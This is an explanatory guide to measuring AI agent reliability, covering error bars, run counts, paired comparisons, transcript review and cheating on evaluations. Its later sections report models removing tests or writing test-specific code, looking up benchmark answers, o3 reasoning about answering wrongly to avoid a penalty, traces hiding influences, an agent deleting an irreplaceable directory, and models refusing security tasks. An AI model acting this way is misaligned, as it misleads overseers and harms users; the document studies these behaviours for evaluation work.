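Anthropic introduces pass^k by cubing a 75% success rate, a calculation that is right for a single task or for a suite where every task has the same rate. Anthropic also describes pass^k as falling to 0% by ten trials, but for this agent it levels off at 50%, because half the tasks never fail. Applying the average rate to every task also overstates pass@3, giving 98% when the true figure is 94%.

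In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a mean pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on any run, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. It must therefore solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

### Error bars for 40 tasks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from all the tasks it could have included. Chance therefore affects the score in two ways, through how hard the sampled tasks are and how well the trials on them happen to go.

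The shop can calculate both parts for the agent above. Half its tasks have a pass rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0.5, so every task is 0.25 away from the mean of 0.75. The variance between tasks is the average squared distance, 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within a task is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for the tasks it always passes and 0.25 for the others, so the average is 0.125.

Repeating the trials reduces only the second part. With *n* tasks and *K* runs, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the error in the average, is

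√((0.0625 + 0.125 / *K*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score:

| Runs of the 40 tasks | Calculation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.96 × √(0.1875 / 40) | ±13 points |
| Five | 1.96 × √(0.0875 / 40) | ±9 points |
| Unlimited | 1.96 × √(0.0625 / 40) | ±8 points |
| Five, for these 40 tasks only | 1.96 × √(0.025 / 40) | ±5 points |

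Five runs are clearly better than one, but more runs can't reduce the margin below ±8, because the shop would still have only 40 tasks.

The last row leaves out the variance between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers this appropriate only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. The shop can use ±5 when it checks whether an update has broken anything on its regression suite. It needs ±9 to estimate how the agent will do with new customers. Even that may be too narrow, because the formula assumes random sampling and the team chose many of its tasks from complaints.

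An easy mistake is to count the 200 trials from five runs as 200 independent observations, which would give a margin of ±6 rather than ±9. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) print a formula with this error in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, though they later warn against it, and the intervals they report are much wider than the formula would produce.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. His correction accounts for how much the scores within each group of related questions vary together. The shop's matched pairs, such as the two kettle tasks with different delivery dates, also need this correction. Here it could narrow the interval, because an agent may pass one task in a pair for the same reason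 that it fails the other. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations with long-established methods.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. Suppose a model's pass rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the normal temperature. The variance is then 1/12 between tasks and 1/6 within them. If at temperature 0 the model always passed the tasks with rates above one half and always failed the rest, the variance within tasks would fall to zero, but the variance between tasks would rise to 1/4. The margin of error for one run per task would not change, and further runs would no longer reduce it.

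The formula also fails when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that passed every trial would get a margin of error of zero, even though it might still pay the wrong person in later runs.

### More tasks or more runs

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

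For the shop's agent, the ICC is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or about 0.33. An ICC near 1 means that each task gives nearly the same result on every run, so repeated runs add little. An ICC near 0 means that the tasks have similar pass rates and most of the variation in results comes from chance.

Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of trials is best spread over as many different tasks as possible. The shop's 200 trials give a margin of ±9 as five runs of 40 tasks, but would give ±6 as one run of 200 tasks. That comparison doesn't include the work of writing and checking the other 160 tasks, so the shop should probably run its 40 tasks five times. A team with a large public benchmark and little money for computation should run as many different tasks as it can instead of repeating them.

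The study measured the ICC of several agents by running most of them 64 times on each question. On the hardest level of GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants, two models with web search gave these results (the variance within tasks follows from the other published figures):

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| Variance between tasks | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| Variance within tasks | about 0.044 | about 0.094 |
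| ICC | 0.30 | 0.63 |

GPT-5's results on the same question varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's, which were steady because GPT-4o nearly always failed. GPT-5 still had a higher ICC because the questions differed more widely in difficulty for it than for GPT-4o. The variances therefore don't support the conclusion by Mustahsan and colleagues that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate.

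Their advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises is therefore wrong. If the shop improves its agent until it passes every task 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 75% to 90% and the variance within tasks falls from 0.125 to 0.09. The agent is now more consistent, but its ICC falls from 0.33 to 0 because the tasks no longer differ in difficulty. The ICC is useful for deciding how to divide a budget between tasks and runs, but the variance within tasks is a better measure of consistency.

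Two or three runs are also too few to estimate the ICC well. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.43 with two trials per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. The study's formula treats the variance of the observed pass rates as the variance between tasks, but with few trials those rates still vary a good deal by chance.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Most of the time the shop wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. If both attempt the same 40 tasks, the team can compare them task by task. Suppose one run of each gives these illustrative results:

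| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 29 | 1 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 5 |

The old version scores 75% and the new one 85%. A team that looked only at these two scores would calculate a margin of ±17 points for the difference. The paired calculation takes the difference on each task, which is +1 five times, −1 once and 0 on the other 34. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 6/40 − 0.10² = 0.14, so the margin is

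1.96 × √(0.14 / 40) ≈ ±12 points

Pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty because a hard task is usually hard for both versions. It only requires keeping the result for each task. The gain of 10 points here could still be luck. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, uses only the six tasks where the versions got different results. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

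The team can narrow the margin further by running both versions several times and comparing their pass rates on each task. Wang measured how much this helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and only their overall scores from a single run are compared, the difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing results task by task or averaging over repeated answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

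Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on various benchmarks and found that random variation in the answers usually contributed more to the paired difference than the choice of questions did. In the ICC study, the variance between tasks was usually the larger part, but that study measured one agent at a time. When a team subtracts one agent's results from another's, most of the shared difficulty cancels out and the random variation in each trial remains.

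A team that compares many versions should also expect false alarms. Six versions make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold an average of 0.75 pairs would appear to differ even if all six versions were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

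### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

The team should choose the number of runs before the test, based on the smallest gain that would matter. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard power calculation for this. If two agents are each run *n* times, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from one run to the next, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

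To keep false alarms to 5%, the team accepts a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To detect a real gain 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Therefore

Δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

and, solving for *n*,

*n* ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

The median σ in their experiment was 1.5 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points with that σ requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a gain of 1 point requires 36 runs of each, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. One run of each agent is enough to detect a gain of 10 points.

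These figures apply to a suite of 500 tasks. With the shop's 40 tasks, chance affects the score much more. The within-task variance of 0.125 gives a σ of √(0.125 / 40), or 5.6 points. Five runs of each version would detect a gain of 10 points, but detecting a gain of 2 points would take 123 runs of each. The shop should accept that its suite can't reveal small improvements.

The calculation also leaves out the variance between tasks, because σ comes from repeating the same 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues don't stress this limit. Nine runs can show that one agent scores higher on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would do better on a new set of bugs. Wang makes this criticism of any study that measures noise only by repeating runs.

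Their models were also open, with average scores between 16% and 64%, and σ depends on the agent. A model that scores 95% on 500 tasks can't have a σ much above 1 point, because few of its results are uncertain. Running a suite about five times and calculating σ from the results is a sensible way to decide whether more runs are worthwhile.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An agent that gives the right refund on average may still treat identical requests differently, fail when a customer words her message another way, or report success with great confidence when it is wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of such problems, based on how engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants. The researchers, all at Princeton University, scale each measure so that 1 is best:

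| Property | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of trials passed |
| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is from trial to trial |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
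| | Environment | The same ratio when field names and data formats change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
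| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it broke a rule |

One of their examples is an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five trials. With *p* = 0.6, its outcome consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. The shop's agent has an outcome consistency of 1 on half its tasks and 0 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. With only five trials per task, the measured average would be closer to 0.6, because a task with even odds of success rarely splits evenly between successes and failures.

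The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The researchers keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers another group had verified. They ran each agent five times on every task under normal conditions, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Accuracy rose steadily over that period. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, so the researchers conclude that greater capability has brought only small gains in reliability.

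The individual measures are more informative than the total. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar types of action from trial to trial but varied the order. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better, yet on τ-bench most models' confidence barely indicated which tasks they had failed. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures. The shop therefore can't safely let the agent pay customers whenever it reports high confidence. The newest models broke fewer rules, but the most common violation for all models was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

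Several of these measures show a real gap between capability and reliability, but the overall score probably exaggerates it. Most models already scored near the top on faults and changed formats, leaving little room for improvement. The fault test may also have been too easy. It injects faults into 20% of calls, but the code the researchers print retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, so only about 2% of all calls would still fail.

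Outcome consistency isn't fully separate from accuracy either. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score of 1, which may help explain why some weak models appeared consistent. An agent that passes 95% of its trials scores at least 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that near-perfect accuracy would also make an agent reliable, but say current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They used one harness per benchmark and a model judge for the safety measures, so a different set-up could change the results.

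The shop doesn't need all twelve measures. Five runs of its suite already measure outcome consistency and variation in cost, and show which tasks the agent passes only some of the time. Rewording each customer's message in a few ways would test the agent on the measure where models differed most. It would also be more realistic than repeating the same message, since two customers with leaking kettles are unlikely to describe them in the same words.

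## Reading transcripts and reasoning traces

A pass rate shows how often the agent failed but not why. When the shop's agent refuses a valid refund, it may have misread the delivery date, the order lookup may have timed out, or the model playing the customer may have given the wrong order number. An agent that passes may have succeeded by luck or done harm along the way. The team has to read transcripts to tell these cases apart.

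In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to take part in about 30% of its trials. The transcripts of those trials ran to around 800 messages, and almost everything the model wrote in them was a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The refusals counted as failures in its pass rate, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

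An agent can pass a trial while causing damage that the grader misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The grader scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

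Transcripts can also reveal a broken test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how 13 models handled the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Checking by hand, they found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the answer key required something the written policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

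Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half, which is slightly more than their data support. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the 25 faulty tasks was about 1.6%, so the agents had almost no chance of passing them consistently. But no one ran the agents on corrected versions of those tasks, which might be harder than the 25 sound ones.

Their transcripts also revealed a difference between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy doesn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. For an agent that issues refunds, that difference could matter more than several points of pass rate.

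### Reading a sample by hand

The shop's five runs of 40 tasks produced 200 transcripts, of which 50 are failures. That is few enough to read all the failures and a sample of the passes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by the UK AI Security Institute, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and others. It suggests a sample that includes transcripts of different lengths, tasks with mixed results, trials that hit a limit, and passes that took suspiciously few steps. The team should read some transcripts from start to finish, but for others the beginning and end may be enough.

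On the first reading, it helps to write down what happened in ordinary words, without choosing from a list of categories. A note might read "customer said the parcel came on the 9th, database says the 3rd, agent believed her". After a few dozen notes, the reader can group them into kinds of failure and count each one. The shop's count might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Kind of failure | Failed trials | Tasks affected | What to do |
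|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the customer's date over the database's | 17 | 6 | State in the instructions which date counts |
| Can't find the order and gives up | 12 | 5 | Improve the search tool |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 9 | 4 | Add tasks with discounts and part returns |
| Simulated customer strays from her instructions | 7 | 3 | Repair the simulation |
| Grader rejects a correct reply | 5 | 2 | Repair the grader |

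In this example, the agent wasn't at fault in 12 of the 50 failures. The number of tasks matters as well as the number of trials, because five failures on one odd task are weaker evidence about the agent than five failures on different tasks.

Failure categories should stay broad. Rahman and colleagues had two models sort mistakes into 10 families and, within those, 88 finer types. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for families but only 0.30 for the finer types. Counts of specific failures may therefore depend heavily on which model or person sorts them.

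Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting each behaviour in passes as well as failures. If the agent also accepts the customer's date in a third of its passes, the habit may be harmless when the two dates lead to the same decision. A behaviour that is more common in failures is more likely to cause them, but hard tasks could also be producing both the behaviour and the failures. The team can test whether the behaviour is the cause by changing the instruction and rerunning the tasks.

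For each failed trial, the reader should also look for the first decisive error, the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Otherwise the team may fix a consequence and leave its cause in place. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 transcripts and found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from an earlier error in reasoning or planning.

*CodeTracer* (2026) describes a way to find the first error by working backwards from the failed test and asking at each point which earlier decision caused the problem. Suppose the shop's agent refuses a refund on the grounds that 36 days have passed. It counted the days and applied the policy correctly, but it counted from the order date, which it had mistaken for the delivery date several steps earlier. That mistake is the decisive error, although it only became visible in the refusal. *TrajAudit* (2026) instructs annotators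 to mark a step only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, so an agent that considers the order date and then rejects it hasn't made an error.

Finding the error early in the transcript matters because agents usually don't recover. In the trials that Rahman and colleagues analysed, agents went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time after a first mistake, and 38.5% of the time they never noticed the mistake. An agent was also 11 to 14 times as likely to get a step wrong if it had got the previous one wrong. Some of that increase may reflect harder tasks, but it shows that mistakes in real transcripts are far from independent, unlike those in the 20-step formula.

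Teams can then turn the common kinds of failure into new tasks or graders. To test for the mistaken date, the shop could write several orders in which the order date and the delivery date lead to different decisions. A code grader could also check the number of days in the agent's reply against the delivery date in the database.

### Searching transcripts with models

Reading by hand stops being practical at a few hundred transcripts. CAISI (2025) had too many to review when it searched its own evaluations for cheating, so it built a tool in which language models read them. Each reviewing model receives the following:

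- a rubric with a category for each known kind of cheating on that benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new
- the transcript, with the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results
- information about the task, such as its original score and the intended solution

The reviewer lists the categories that apply, along with a justification, the relevant message numbers and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the scores from three different models and reports cases with an average of at least 5. Averaging should reduce false alarms, though it could drop a case that only one model noticed.

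The joint paper by Dubois and colleagues describes a more general procedure and illustrates it with Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching transcripts. The UK institute built the library with the company Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Dubois and colleagues call any automated check for a pattern a scanner, whether it searches for a phrase or asks a model a question. Their seven steps are to define the purpose, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results.

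Their example begins with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, the set of security exercises. The researchers removed empty and incomplete trials from the logs and put the remaining records in one format. A team that does this should count the trials it removes, because the incomplete ones may be those in which the test software failed. The researchers then read a small sample and saw agents refusing key steps or giving up halfway.

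Their first scanner searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It missed some refusals because models phrase them in many ways. They replaced it with a model that read each whole transcript and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. Sometimes the model began working on the security exercise instead of labeling the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.

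To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 at detecting whether the agent refused. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. The scanner also chose the correct label from the four options 99.0% of the time. While checking the results, the researchers noticed agents that abandoned a task by claiming it couldn't be solved. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the new version against the hand-labelled transcripts again.

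That high score is for a behaviour that is fairly easy to recognise, and one person supplied all the labels. The second comparison is also weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers had used the validation results to revise the definition.

Results are less impressive when the question requires more judgement. Kirgis and colleagues also asked two models which of the 50 airline tasks were faulty and compared the answers with their own manual review:

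| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Separate manual review by Amazon | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only one of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged nine that the researchers considered sound. These errors would make it a poor final judge, but it would still be a good first filter because a person could check the 33 tasks it flagged instead of all 50. The two manual reviews differed on nine tasks, so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

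The accuracy a scanner needs depends on what the team wants to know. If the shop is looking for payments to the wrong person, it should accept many false alarms, because a clerk can dismiss each one quickly and a missed case could be expensive. If it wants to report how often the agent is rude, false alarms and missed cases both distort the figure, so the team would need to measure both error rates, as it did for its model judge.

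The shop's rubric for the mistaken dates could give an example of the error, in which the database lists delivery on the 3rd, the customer says the 9th, and the agent counts from the 9th. It could also give two examples that don't qualify, one where the agent mentions the 9th but counts from the 3rd, and one where the database has no delivery date. Without the examples that don't qualify, a model may flag every transcript in which a customer disputes a date.

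Dubois and colleagues also suggest that a scanner write its explanation before its grade and cite the messages that support its verdict, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Long transcripts are better split into parts, and the team has to validate the scanner again whenever it changes the model. *Transect* (2026), a tool built on Inspect Scout, turns a long transcript into a report whose entries link back to the original turns, which makes the cited evidence easier to check.

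Kirgis and colleagues argue that models can check other models' transcripts because looking for one stated behaviour is much easier than carrying out the whole task. They are answering the objection that someone must then check the checking model. Their argument is plausible for refusals and persuasion, which leave clear signs in the text. But transcripts can expose a route to the answers only if an agent takes it, as the criteria in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) imply, so no transcript scanner can find an open route that no agent has used.

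### How accurately people and models find the decisive step

Recognizing that an agent refused is easier than finding where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to label failures by teams of agents. The experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Agreement also varies with the kind of work. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 among three annotators choosing the decisive step. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Pro, all three chose different steps in 24 of 110 transcripts, and the published data leave those transcripts out. The customer-service result is encouraging for the shop, whose transcripts are similar. But leaving disputed cases out of a benchmark makes locating errors look easier than it is.

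Models are much less accurate. The best method Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. A newer method, *FALAT* (2026), found the step in 46.0% of the transcripts from automatically generated teams and 29.1% of those from a hand-built team. When Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on single agents, the best result was 26.8% for software tasks and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as transcripts grew longer. Two people labelling the same material agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73.

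All these figures measure agreement with human labels, which may be wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the labels by restarting the agent. They took 47 failed trials by the open model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified and rebuilt the exact state of the environment after selected steps. From each state they let the agent continue many times and recorded how often it succeeded. In one trial, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before its sixth step and in none of 32 from just after it. The sixth step was a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

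Four OpenAI models searched the same 47 transcripts for the first mistake in each. The agent's success rate did not fall at 66% of the steps they picked. The models picked the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers. They picked an earlier step in 67, a later one in 88, and reported no mistake in 26. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful trials, while a human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 each reported at most one.

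These results don't prove that the labels were wrong. The success rate before a step already reflects the mistakes that the agent usually makes later. If the agent would misread the same file in every restart, its success rate is already zero before it opens the file and can't fall any further. The misreading is still a mistake that developers would want to fix. Under the rubric for the first mistake, judges are also supposed to ignore passive reading, but 81% of the steps with the largest fall were reads, so the judges were often labeling something different from what the experiment measured.

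The experiment usually compared only 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, too few to reliably detect a small drop in the agent's chance of success. In simulations, the method identified the exact step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 trials, the agent's chance of success declined over several steps, so no single step accounted for most of the decline.

The findings are clearer about when to restart a failing agent. Restarting at a point chosen from measured success rates raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step chosen by a model lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. Shen and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded data, assuming that the first method never interrupts a trial that would have succeeded. When they actually restarted the agent, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

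A model that can't identify the exact step where a run went wrong may still save a reader time. The failed transcripts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposes a few suspicious passages, and a person confirms, moves or rejects each one. The reader may accept these suggestions too easily. To check for this, the shop's clerks could label some transcripts before seeing the model's suggestions, then compare their labels with the suggestions.

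For an expensive or puzzling failure, the shop can use restarts itself by saving the database and conversation after each step, then running the agent ten times from before and after the suspected mistake. This takes far fewer restarts than measuring a whole transcript, which took Shen and colleagues an average of 331.

### What a reasoning trace is evidence of

Developers often read the reasoning trace to learn why an agent did something. A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. In the kettle task, the agent might misread the delivery date, write that the parcel arrived 21 days ago instead of 12, and still refund $48, because both figures are within the 30-day limit. The trial passes, and the error goes unnoticed until a customer's parcel is close to the deadline. An agent can also work out the right amount and then enter a different one.

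A scanner can catch the second problem. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes one, built in Inspect Scout, that checks whether a model's final answer agrees with the conclusion of its trace. It ignores possibilities the model considered and dropped. It doesn't check whether the facts are right, so it would miss the misread delivery date. It also isn't meant to show what happens inside the model.

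A reasoning trace consists of words the model produced, while the computation that selected them took place inside the network. The words become input to later computation, and the model may depend on them to keep track of a long problem. But something that never appears in the trace can also change the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a user's opinion. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reviewer who relied on the traces would have missed the hint's influence most of the time.

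However, a model can follow a simple hint like this without writing anything down, as METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When METR made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them in writing, the traces nearly always showed it doing so. A trace is therefore more informative about behaviour that takes long reasoning, such as planning a way around a restriction, than about a small bias in a quick decision.

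Both experiments used models from 2025, and their results may not apply to newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, which makes its visible reasoning less dependable for oversight.

Statements in a trace can still be valuable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trace in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would be penalised. A grader with only the answers would have recorded a lack of knowledge. The team can investigate an explicit statement like that, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model had no such reason.

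The team also has to know whether it has the full trace, because some products show only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the sentence a reviewer needs. Sometimes there is little reasoning to read. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, two reasoning models used very few reasoning tokens even though the testers had set their effort to high.

Suppose the shop suspects that its agent is less generous to customers who write angrily. The traces may never mention tone, even if it affects the decision. A better test is to write the same request in a polite and an angry version, run each several times and compare the refunds. The log of tool calls is a more reliable record of what the agent did than its reasoning. If the agent writes in its trace that it checked the customer's identity but the log contains no such call, the check didn't happen.

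## Cheating, leaked answers and models that recognise a test

Transcripts sometimes show that an agent passed a task without doing the work, or behaved well after noticing signs that it was being tested. Four problems of this kind can distort a score, and they need different remedies.

The shop could run into all of these problems. If the team puts its 40 tasks and their answers on a public website, the developer of a later model may collect the page as training data. If someone leaves the reference solutions in a folder the agent can open, it may find the answers during the test. Both are called contamination. An agent could also exploit the grader, for instance by adding a row to the refunds table without calling the payment tool. Or it might recognise the test, perhaps because all the customers live at the same invented address, and check identities more carefully than it would for real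 customers.

### Answers in the training data and on the web

A team can reduce the risk that a model saw the answers in training by using tasks newer than its training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of the model's public web data. A task first published in June 2025 can't be in that data, but the model also learned from private data, for which the card gives no end date.

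New tasks don't prevent cheating if the agent can search the web. CAISI points out that an agent can look up the answers to a benchmark published after the agent's release.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web before it answers, on six sets of medical questions. They checked whether search results pointed to a benchmark's own pages or to exam sites, whether pages contained the question, and whether they also contained the answer. The agent retrieved the answer to about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, compared with 1% for the newer MedXpertQA. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old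 set.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%, but their data support a smaller effect. The figure matches a comparison on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no search result pointed to a benchmark page. That comparison assumes the 77 questions are as hard as the rest. On MedMCQA, the agent did worse when such pages turned up (86% against 90%), probably because it searched for longer on hard questions and so found more of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, it retrieved the full answer to only 3 of the 149 questions, so copied answers can explain at most 2 of the 4 points.

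None of this measures contamination from training. With web search switched off, the same agent still scored 89% on MedQA, but that score can't show whether the model had learned medicine or had been trained on the questions.

### What CAISI found in its old logs

CAISI used its model-based review tool to search logs from agent evaluations it had run for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, who summarise the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it actually works. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. People checked each successful case before CAISI counted it.

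| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

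CAISI treats these shares as lower bounds because its tool may have missed some cases. The shares are also averages over several models. The SWE-bench Verified logs covered five models, each of which attempted 498 tasks once. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so the rate for that model was 1%, and both cases of reading later code came from o3. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases. But on CVE-Bench, several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks, which suggests that the problem lay more with the tasks than with any one model.

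Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench exercise, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restores the original tests before scoring, so the edits had no effect.

Some of this behaviour broke no stated rule, because CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not prohibit looking up answers. CAISI's review is therefore better evidence of how much cheating distorted the scores than of how willing the models were to break rules.

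### Five models on the UK institute's security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied rule-breaking more directly in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, and each task had rules about which systems they could attack and how. Nobody prompted them to cheat. A language model read each transcript and labelled any cheating, successful or not. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified.

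All five models cheated in some trials. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Trials with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates can't be compared with CAISI's, which count only successes. The order of closely ranked models may not mean much. With 475 trials, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's rate is about 3 percentage points, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated trials of the same task. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. That conclusion is plausible, but five models from two developers are too few to rule out a relation.

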